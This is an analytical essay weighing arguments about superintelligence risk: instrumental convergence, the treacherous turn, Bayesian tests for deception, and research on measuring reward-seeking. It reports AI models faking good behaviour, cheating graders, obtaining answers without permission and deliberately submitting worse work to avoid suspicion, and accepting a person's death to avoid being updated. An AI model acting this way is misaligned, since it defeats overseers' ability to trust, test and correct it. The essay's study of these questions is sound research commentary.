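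Katja Grace of AI Impacts considers how close an AI's goals would have to be to human values (Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*). Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that you could call faces fragile too, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet AI programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People make that mistake when they draw a face from memory, just as they leave out boredom when they write down human values from memory.

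This is a good argument against expecting large, crude gaps in what an AI learns, but it is less reassuring about a system that searches for whatever scores highest on what it has learned. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that considers many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it considers enough plans, it may pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope use the example to show that such a program wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers, and they are probably right. But it would also be useless for planning operations, because a small flaw in its scoring matters more the more plans it considers.

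### Goals that lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is supposed to make a superintelligence's behaviour partly predictable even if nobody can say what its final goal would be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says a superintelligence would want more resources and control whatever that goal was. People need air, water, food and sunlight, all of which an AI could use for something else. They might also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would give the first a reason to get rid of them. Even if people were no threat, its factories could make the planet too hot for them to live on. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

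This greatly strengthens the lottery argument. Almost any goal that left people out would make a superintelligence dangerous, even if it didn't hate them. But the argument now works only if the system has long-range goals, harming people makes those goals easier to reach, and the system is able to harm them.

The institute argues for the first of these by saying that solving problems over a long period is almost the same thing as pursuing a goal. A system that has to finish a large project must keep returning to its aim whenever something unexpected gets in the way. Grace replies that "goal-directed" covers very different things. It could describe anything from an agent that considers every possible way of getting what it wants, including taking over the world, to a household robot that keeps a house tidy by following a huge list of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north", without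 ever looking for a new way to do so. If agents of the first kind are so dangerous, customers have a reason to prefer something closer to the second.

One of the futures Grace described, in which there is little demand for AI agents, is dated because companies now compete to build them. But an agent can work hard on a task without caring about the distant future. As Grace points out, someone whose main aim is to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time earning money for chess lessons. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so they may not often want an AI that does.

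Carlsmith thinks developers should take advantage of this. He accepts that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong long-term goals could produce a worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. But he wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, whatever the results, and he thinks this refusal could be reliable even if the motives behind it were rather alien. He compares this to image classifiers, which are useful although they make mistakes no human would make. He admits that an AI that also had some long-term goals might look for the nearest strategy its principles didn't forbid, and he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange minds to turn down power.

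### When would a takeover be worth it?

An AI with long-range goals might still have better options than fighting humanity. Grace says that taking over the universe would help her romantic life if she could do it for free, but that it would be so hard and expensive that the idea is laughable. It would be easier for a superintelligence, but she asks whether it would be easy enough to make taking over the best plan.

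A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose an AI gets a value of V by staying within the limits people set, W by taking over successfully, and nothing by trying and failing. If p is its chance of success and it cares only about the average result, it should try only if pW is greater than V, which means

p > V/W

Grace imagines an AI that wants to increase Amazon's market share by legal means. If it could get 80 per cent of what it wanted without a takeover, it would need a better than 80 per cent chance of success to justify attempting one. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might get a billion times more by taking over, so it should try even if its chance of success were only slightly better than one in a billion. Whether a takeover is worthwhile therefore depends on the AI's final goal, which instrumental convergence was supposed to let people ignore.

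The Machine Intelligence Research Institute could reply that V would be small for nearly any goal, because people might switch the AI off or change its goals. That is a fair point about an AI whose goals include how things turn out after people have interfered, but it doesn't apply to one whose only goal is to finish today's task, or one that doesn't object to being switched off.

The institute also discusses the hope that a superintelligence would trade with people rather than kill them, since a country that is better at making everything can still gain by trading with one that is worse. But the institute points out that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue. After that, horses' survival depended on how much people cared about them. The example shows that trade wouldn't protect us for ever. But there are still tens of millions of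 horses, so a little affection can be enough. If an AI with enormous resources cared about people even slightly, it might use a small share of them to keep people alive.

Grace tests the argument by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals, those goals differ from most people's, and they can do things no individual can. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed us, but people mostly keep them under control. She expects the reply that corporations are made of humans and aren't clever or single-minded enough, and says the argument about AI should then include these conditions. It can include at least the one about being made of humans, because a corporation needs living employees and customers, while a superintelligence would need people only until it had machines to replace them.

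### Would it succeed?

The chess games without a rook showed that a smarter player can still lose to someone with a big enough head start. Grace argues that humans owe their power mostly to society and much less to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an ordinary modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it. So an AI slightly cleverer than any human shouldn't be able to invent better weapons than a whole country can. It might also have no money, legal rights or allies.

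The Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks readers to imagine a different opponent: at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than we do. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. The Institute accepts that experiments would slow them down, just as a car that was a hundred times faster wouldn't let you do your shopping a hundred times faster. Grace's argument offers little reassurance about this nation, because it would be a society in its own right. She says herself that AIs with as much combined ability as a million human civilisations could probably take over. The outcome would then depend on how much time people had between the first slightly superhuman AI and the nation of geniuses, and whether they used it well.

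Kraus suggests several measures, such as using cheaper AI models to watch the more powerful ones and protecting biology laboratories better. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents that don't want it to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side, so the agents could make a deal with one another and leave us out. This is possible, but it is another claim about what the AIs would want. AIs with unrelated goals would be rivals for the same resources, and might have as much to fear from one another as from us.

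Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think extinction overwhelmingly likely. The institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments step in soon. To reach that figure, someone would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each of the three links, given the ones before it (0.97^3 is 0.91), and completely sure that the goals would be wrong. The evidence for the links isn't nearly that strong. But someone who was only 60 per cent sure of each would still put the chance of disaster from a superintelligence with the wrong goals at about 22 per cent (0.6^3).

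### Why not kindness?

Critics can also use inscrutability to argue against the forecast. If nobody can know what a superintelligence would be like, nobody can rule out that it would be kind, or that it would have little interest in the physical world and leave us alone. These possibilities are no more far-fetched than hostility. In a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, the geneticist Preston Estep argues that AI's unnatural attributes undermine takeover predictions modeled on humans.

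That is a strong objection to anyone who expects an AI to crave power because people do. Humans fear death and seek status partly because ancestors who did so had more surviving children, and an AI has no such ancestors. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't assume that an AI would love power or fear death as humans do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says an AI wouldn't need a survival instinct, because it could work out that it would achieve less if someone switched it off. When Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to humans, they usually want to show how a selection process can miss its target, not to suggest that AIs will want what we want.

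They can also say that there are possibilities besides kindness and hostility, and that giving these two equal odds repeats the mistake of the man with the lottery ticket. The institute calls it a fallacy to think that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones just because nobody knows the details. People can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, with the right air and enough food. Most ways of arranging the matter on Earth don't provide these, so people probably wouldn't survive in a future that nobody had aimed at human survival.

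This argument would be decisive if a superintelligence were going to rearrange everything. But people already exist, and a system that changed little would leave them alive. Nearly all the ways to arrange the materials in a house are heaps of rubble, yet visitors who don't care about the house usually leave it standing. An indifferent system would be deadly only if it had a use for nearly everything and the power to take it. Defenders of the forecast therefore have to show that the system would want to change the world on a vast scale. That depends on its goals, so they can't predict extinction from ignorance just by counting possible futures.

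If a superintelligence were totally inscrutable, nobody could show that it would cause extinction. People couldn't count its possible goals, because they wouldn't know how to describe them. They would also have no basis for giving extinction any odds, including even odds. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by claiming to know some things about a superintelligence, including how training would distort its goals and why it would want resources. Their forecast can't be more certain than those claims.

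*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says that the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* isn't meant to express complete certainty. It compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is about to swallow poison. A person can say this with confidence without knowing which organ will fail first, but they do know that the vial contains poison and that poison has killed many people before.

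## Can any evidence count for or against a danger that might hide itself?

Evidence can count for or against a danger that might hide itself, but only if a dangerous system would be more or less likely than a safe one to produce that evidence. A chemist can test a vial for poison because poison reacts the same way whether or not anyone is checking, but an AI that knew people were testing it might behave well until the test was over.

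Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. He uses it to argue against a proposal to keep a new AI in a sealed environment, put it through many simulated situations, and release it only if it behaves well in all of them. He argues that an AI with unfriendly goals would also behave well there in order to be released, and would reveal its goals only "when it no longer matters whether we find out".

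An AI that behaves well in a test may want what people want, or it may want something else and need their trust to get it. It would behave the same way in either case.

To plan a treacherous turn, an AI must care about something beyond the test, understand that people are judging it, be able to keep up the pretence, and expect a better opportunity later. Good behaviour is much more reassuring when at least one of these conditions is missing.

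In Danaher's less obvious versions of the idea, an AI might deliberately fail hard tests to seem harmless. It might change how it thought because it suspected that programmers were monitoring its internal workings. It might even let them shut it down because it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. Bostrom does allow for a brief moment when an AI has realised that deception would help but hasn't begun to hide anything, and people would have to catch it then.

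### God's reasons and an AI's

Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning with a defence of belief in God against the problem of evil. That problem starts from the claim that a perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that the deer's suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and that this is evidence against God's existence.

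Sceptical theists accept that such suffering seems pointless but deny that this is a reason to think it is pointless. They argue that humans know of some goods and evils and some of the connections between them, but have no good reason to think these are typical of all that exist. God could therefore have reasons beyond our understanding for allowing the suffering.

Bostrom similarly warns against concluding that an AI is benevolent because it seems so, since a cleverer mind may have long-term plans that people can't detect. In both cases, someone who believes in a very powerful mind, or in the danger of one, dismisses contrary evidence by appealing to the limits of human understanding.

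Danaher thinks Bostrom means this to apply as widely as sceptical theism does, partly because Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI and never makes it obvious what evidence would satisfy him.

Critics think the sceptical theists' defence has unwelcome consequences. Suppose a walker finds a small child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If the walker believes that any suffering might, for all they know, serve a greater good, it is unclear how they can decide whether to help. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg argues that a sceptical theist also can't tell whether God is lying. Rob Lovering argues that the position undermines every argument for God's existence, because each one relies on some claim about what God would do. Sceptical theists have replied to these objections, and Danaher doesn't judge who is right.

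### Too much suspicion or too little?

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions about AI and doesn't choose between them.

One is a reductio, an argument that an idea must be wrong because it leads to absurd beliefs. If an AI could pretend to be stupid, any existing AI might be doing so. Writing in 2015, Danaher gave the examples of Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer, Watson, which might already have been superintelligent and waiting for people to let them onto the roads and into hospitals. He compares this doubt with the philosopher David Hume's doubt about induction. Hume argued that nobody can infer that the sun will rise tomorrow just because it has always risen before. He was right in a sense, but people sensibly ignore the point in daily life. If Bostrom's doubt is the same one applied only to AI, developers should ignore it too and carry on with careful testing.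 Danaher suggests that people who debate AI risk take some scenarios seriously merely because they are possible.

The other conclusion is that people should worry more than Bostrom does. A scenario may seem outlandish only because people are used to what beings like themselves can do. If nobody has any idea how a superintelligence would reason, the outlandish scenarios deserve more weight, and people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system is already waiting to act against them. They couldn't trust the benefits of AI either, since years of help might still be part of a harmful plan.

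Danaher admits that God and an AI differ in several ways. God is supposed to be maximally intelligent and powerful, while a superintelligence would only be far more so than humans. Belief in God affects nearly everything else a person believes, but suspicion of AI affects only how people deal with AI. Sceptical theists explain away apparent evil, whereas Bostrom explains away apparent good. If God made the universe, everything in it is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas developers see only what an AI does in an artificial setting. Danaher thinks this last difference favours the more worried conclusion, because people would have less evidence about an AI than about God.

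But developers can copy an AI, look inside it, and change one of its beliefs to see what it does differently. Nobody can do these things to God, so developers have ways to gather evidence that sceptical theists don't.

The comparison with Hume is also weaker than it looks. Hume's doubt applies equally to everything and gives no reason to expect the sun not to rise, whereas the treacherous turn gives a reason to expect a change, because an AI's incentives would be different once people could no longer stop it. Similarly, an employer can suspect that a new recruit is punctual only because they are on probation without doubting induction. Nobody had any evidence that Watson had long-term goals or knew that people were testing it, so someone can worry about a superintelligence without worrying about Watson.

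The reductio works against someone who thinks no evidence could ever be reassuring. But unlimited suspicion doesn't clearly support stopping AI research either, because an AI might want people to shut it down as part of its plan. This leaves people as stuck as the walker in the woods.

### The coworker's cookies

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should make testable predictions about current AIs. They don't ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. But every day millions of people use AIs in situations that training never covered, and they rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.

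Yudkowsky and Soares think nice behaviour is weak evidence about an AI's goals. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that developers kept training the models until they sounded friendly, and that many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that an AI that acts nice 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice.

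Barnett and colleagues reply that people could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be acting out of kindness, a desire to poison everyone, or many other motives, but nobody should believe in a poisoning plot without specific evidence of one.

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining everything after the fact. The two had not predicted that AIs as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly, but when this happened they said their theory had allowed for it all along. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some bad behaviour as evidence of "alien drives", including xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that this example isn't alien, since Hitler was human.

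One reader of their essay added that Yudkowsky shouldn't get credit for foreseeing that AIs would cheat to get a reward, because researchers had noticed this much earlier. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Yudkowsky's 2024 dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* answered a similar charge before this one was made. In it, a salesman says that everyone who has invested with Bernie Bankman has got back 144 per cent of their money after two years, and he dismisses doubts as mere theory. Yudkowsky's spokesman for good reasoning, the Epistemologist, replies that nobody has observed Bankman's honesty either. Bankman could be investing well, or he could be paying early investors with money from later ones. Past payments fit both explanations, so people have to consider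 what else they know, such as how common each kind of fund is.

The salesman also calls the Epistemologist's theory unfalsifiable, because it doesn't say when the fund will collapse. The Epistemologist answers with an example about a coin. If you say the coin always lands heads and I say it is fair, one toss could prove you wrong but not me. That doesn't make your theory more likely. This is correct, but if I were wrong, more tosses would still give evidence against me. A fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. So the example also suggests asking Yudkowsky what run of results would make him less worried.

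*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by S.K., replies to Barnett and colleagues line by line. S.K. argues that no known AI could survive without people or take over the world, so none would gain anything by trying. That explains why nobody has seen a serious attempt, but it also makes the lack of attempts weak evidence for either side.

The story about cookies is convincing because people know that hardly any coworkers are poisoners, and that the few who are tend to have recognisable reasons. The one about Bankman convinces because real investors rarely earn 20 per cent every year. Each story relies on a different starting probability from ordinary life. People have no comparable record for AI, which is partly why they disagree about it.

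### How much should a good record reassure anyone?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work this out. Suppose there is a 0.20 chance that a system is deceptive and a 0.80 chance that it is honest. A deceptive system would behave well in some period of ordinary use with probability 0.95, and an honest one with probability 0.99. If the system behaves well, the chance that it is deceptive is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.190 / 0.982 ≈ 0.19

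The good behaviour has lowered the figure by less than one percentage point. Now suppose there is a test that honest systems pass with probability 0.95 and deceptive ones with probability only 0.30. If the system passes, the chance that it is deceptive is

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.82 ≈ 0.07

Starting from 0.20 each time, the results are:

| | Deceptive system passes | Honest system passes | Chance of deception after a pass | Chance of deception after a failure |
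|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Better test | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.78 |

A failure in ordinary use matters much more than a success. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to look at the unusual cases. They mention an Anthropic evaluation in which nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to let a person die to avoid being updated. But the figure of 0.56 depends on honest systems failing only one time in a hundred. If they fail five times in a hundred because they are confused or playing a role, a failure is no evidence of deception.

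A long record of good behaviour can be far more reassuring than a short one. After a hundred independent periods of ordinary use without a failure, the chance of deception would fall from 0.20 to about 0.004. Barnett and colleagues therefore have a strong case that today's AIs aren't both deceptive and careless, since such systems would have slipped up in some of their many conversations. But the periods aren't independent if a system is waiting for a real opportunity. It will behave well in every period until then, so the later periods provide no evidence beyond the first.

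Bayes' theorem also rules out one kind of unfalsifiable belief, in which suspicion of an AI rises whether or not it misbehaves. Before a test, the possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the starting probability. In ordinary use, that average is 0.982 × 0.19 + 0.018 × 0.56, or about 0.20. Someone who says good behaviour is no comfort at all must think a deceptive system is just as likely to show it as an honest one, in which case bad behaviour is no evidence of deception either.

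So the disagreement is largely about whether anyone can find tests that deceptive systems usually fail.

### Changing what a model believes

Reinforcement learning creates a milder version of the problem. An automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

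Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the testing organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, found a way to separate them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they changed what models believed about the grader and watched how the models' behaviour changed. Simply telling a model what the grader would reward was unreliable, because the model might respond as if it were being tested. When the researchers tried this, one model treated the statement as a trap.

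Instead, for each belief, they trained models on about 4,600 made-up news articles, memos, textbooks and other documents that treated the belief as true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on this, so a model couldn't just copy the behaviour.

Most of the experiments used harmless differences in programming style. In the language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers therefore taught it at the same time that users preferred loops, and taught a second copy of the model the reverse. They then calculated

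grader gap = A − B

A is how often the first copy uses comprehensions, and B is how often the second copy does. If A were 80 per cent and B were 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points, and the model would be siding with the grader. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so training hadn't just made them more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

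They then tried the method on honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, which it needs to complete its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. This is how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise:

| | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
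|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test, where it could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. Someone who tested only the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

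### Testing the test

Nobody knew o3's motives in advance, so the researchers also tested the method on models whose motives they did know. They trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it worked for two of the copies, but the one trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the copy's training rather than the test. They have some grounds, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users.

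Redwood Research, another AI safety group, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. After the models learned to cheat, the average grader gap rose from 33 points to 86 in the first and from 2 to 15 in the second. This fitted Redwood's impression that the first model had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

Experiments like these could provide measured probabilities to replace the invented ones in the Bayesian example. If researchers build many systems with hidden motives and a test catches 70 per cent of them, they have some basis for saying that a deceptive system would pass with probability 0.30. In 2025 four teams competed in an "auditing game" to investigate a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system and to conceal that it did so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built and released a similar model so that others could test their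 own methods. But a motive that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that developed on its own. Højmark and colleagues admit that their three trained copies had probably learned surface patterns more than deep preferences.

Other researchers have looked for misbehaviour directly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that in controlled tests, leading models sometimes behaved as if they were secretly pursuing another agenda, and it describes an early training method for reducing this. Højmark and colleagues report that the benefits of this kind of training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

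In April 2026 Anthropic reported an incident with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In 2015 Danaher had used the idea that AIs might pretend to be less capable than they are as an example of absurd suspicion. But the model wrote down its reason where people could read it, and wanting to get away with cheating on one task is very different from planning to take over the world.

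The o3 results don't show a treacherous turn either. A model might want a high score for its own sake, or so that people would trust it with more power later. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish between these motives, and only the second would be a reason for a treacherous turn. The versions they tested also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI sold.

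But the study partly answers the charge of unfalsifiability. The researchers expected the grader gap to grow during reinforcement learning, and they could have found that it stayed the same or shrank. So the claim that training produces unintended motives hidden by good behaviour is testable on today's models. Barnett and colleagues could accept the result, since they count cheating for rewards among the more plausible risks. Yudkowsky and Soares's much stronger claim, that a superintelligence's motives would almost certainly be deadly, needs other evidence.

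### What if the AI knows about the test?

A superintelligence might notice that someone had changed its beliefs and hide its real preferences. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility for more capable models, and are unsure whether their method will keep working on them. A reader commenting on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the method works now only because nobody has used it in training, so models haven't learned to distrust the documents it uses to change their beliefs. If developers began to reward models for having a small grader gap, the models might learn to fake one. If deceptive systems came to pass as often as honest ones, a pass would leave the chance of deception unchanged at 0.20.

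Even today the method is better at finding reward-seeking than at ruling it out. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before they got reliable results. Finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work.

People may still get some warning before any AI is good enough to fool every test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues reply that an AI could have some power and still be far from able to take over, just as Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through a stage like this, in which people can see problems and correct them.

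If they are right, some AIs with bad motives should give themselves away by hiding those motives clumsily or acting too soon. If AIs that could plan ahead and knew that people were judging them kept passing tests that reliably caught planted deceivers, that would be fairly good evidence against the danger. But if developers responded to failures by simply training a model not to do whatever they had caught it doing, the model might learn only which behavior they could catch.

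If a superintelligence could control everything people could measure about it, they would learn nothing by testing it. They would have to rely on what they had learned from earlier AIs, so they need to run the most informative tests while AIs are still likely to fail them.

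## How should risk be analysed when the system cannot be modelled in detail?

Analysts can compare precautions without a detailed model of a system, but only if they know something about how it could cause harm. In the 1950s nobody could foresee everything that nuclear power would change, but engineers could say that a particular reactor might melt down and that a thick concrete shell would contain some of the damage. People disagree about whether anyone knows even that much about a superintelligence, and about what to do if nobody does.

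### What does ignorance imply?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology. Printing helped bring about the scientific revolution, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and nobody in Gutenberg's time knew what was coming. Cowen thinks people would still choose printing "in a heartbeat". He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also warns that people who keep arguing about AI talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how something could destroy everything than how a complicated society would adapt.

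Cowen expects some readers to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replies that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. Decades of American dominance and slow technological change are ending anyway, so people who reject AI may face the upheaval and gain nothing in return. AI could also help with other threats to humanity, and he sees no case for waiting while China catches up. He also supports research on aligning AI with human aims and has funded some.

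Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander couldn't find a strong version of Cowen's case, so he tried three versions.

Cowen might mean that extinction is unlikely because new technologies have never caused it. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. No alien starship has ever killed humanity, but only because none has ever come. People can get whatever answer they like about the risk from AI by choosing what to compare it to. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a cleverer human species replaced an older one, and says the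 older one died out every time.

Cowen might also mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, and so has a 1 per cent chance. But anyone could then lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as to hand out gingerbread. Or he might mean that a risk should be treated as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people before anyone had studied the question.

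Alexander is right about all three, but he makes a similar mistake. He writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50 per cent probability. But that figure, like the lottery player's "fifty-fifty", depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Alexander's own estimate at the time, a 33 per cent chance of extinction, avoids this problem because he reached it by thinking about AI, not by counting possibilities.

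He also says little about Cowen's best argument, which is about choices and not odds. If the risk were 33 per cent whether or not developers slowed down, slowing down would achieve nothing. A delay is worthwhile if

reduction in risk × loss from a catastrophe > cost of the delay

Suppose ten million people would die because a year's delay held up new AI-designed medicines. Extinction would kill about eight billion, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Anyone who puts the risk at 33 per cent could easily believe that a year of safety research would lower it that much. But Cowen could answer that a delay might *raise* the risk, for example by letting less careful developers get ahead. To find out who is right, people need to know something about the AI and those building it.

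### When the argument itself may be wrong

Someone who has an argument for doom should also allow for the possibility that the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to do this. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The argument provides only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with reports that a risk is low. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times what the report claimed.

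Very high estimates come down for the same reason. Suppose an argument implies a 95 per cent chance of doom, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that it is sound and the risk is 5 per cent if it isn't. The overall risk is

(0.95 × 0.50) + (0.05 × 0.50) = 0.475 + 0.025 = 0.50

Most of this result depends on the two figures that the argument doesn't provide:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Total if the risk is otherwise 1% | Total if it is otherwise 5% | Total if it is otherwise 25% |
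|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 50% | 48% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 86% | 86% | 88% |

The original 95 per cent matters much less. If the argument implied 99 per cent instead, the 50 per cent in the middle of the table would rise only to 52. The research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who put the risk above 90 per cent, must therefore be nearly certain that their argument is sound, or think that doom would be very likely even if it weren't.

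Finding a flaw in an argument for doom doesn't show that the risk is zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The formula also applies to critics' own arguments. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming would emerge by itself at 0.1 per cent or less. If there were an 80 per cent chance that their reasoning was sound, and a 10 per cent chance of scheming if it wasn't, the total chance of scheming would be about 2 per cent, twenty times their upper figure.

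Ord and colleagues suggest judging whether an argument is sound by looking separately at its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics well, but their model left out the effect of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, so the explosion yielded fifteen megatons instead of the four to eight they expected.

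The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. In a paper with about thirty steps, physicists put the risk that a particle collider at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had even a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. The paper did contain an error, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far, and anyone alive to check would observe that however high the risk was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was still extremely low.

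The arguments about superintelligence contain hardly any calculation, so any errors are probably in the theory or the model. Someone could be right that agents with long-range goals would compete with people for resources, but wrong that training would produce such agents. The less developers can see inside a system, the harder it is to check whether the theory applies to it.

Physicists strengthened the case that the Large Hadron Collider was safe by adding arguments that didn't depend on one another. They first argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They then argued that even black holes that didn't evaporate would not destroy the Earth, because certain dense stars have long lives despite constant bombardment by cosmic rays. The arguments for doom overlap much more. For example, the argument from evolution and the argument from counting possible goals both depend on the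 system having lasting goals of its own.

### Estimates from steps and from experts

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk from AI is Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking. In 2021 he divided the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones had happened:

- Developers can affordably build very capable AI agents that make plans and understand their situation: 65 per cent.
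- They have strong incentives to do so: 80 per cent.
- It is much harder to build agents that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem worth using: 40 per cent.
- Some of these agents seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage: 65 per cent.
- People fail to stop them, and nearly all of humanity permanently loses power: 40 per cent.
- This is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

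Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The first two steps are about technology and business, and people can learn a lot about them without understanding any particular AI. Someone who now treated both as certain would get about 10 per cent from the other four.

The three steps after those require judgements about what an AI would want, what it would do and whether people could stop it. Other researchers who reviewed the report gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. Splitting the risk into steps helps people find out where they disagree, but it doesn't give them the knowledge they need to make these judgements.

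Surveys don't avoid this problem, because the experts who answer still need some basis for the numbers they give. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked another group how likely this was to happen *because people could not control AI*, and the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

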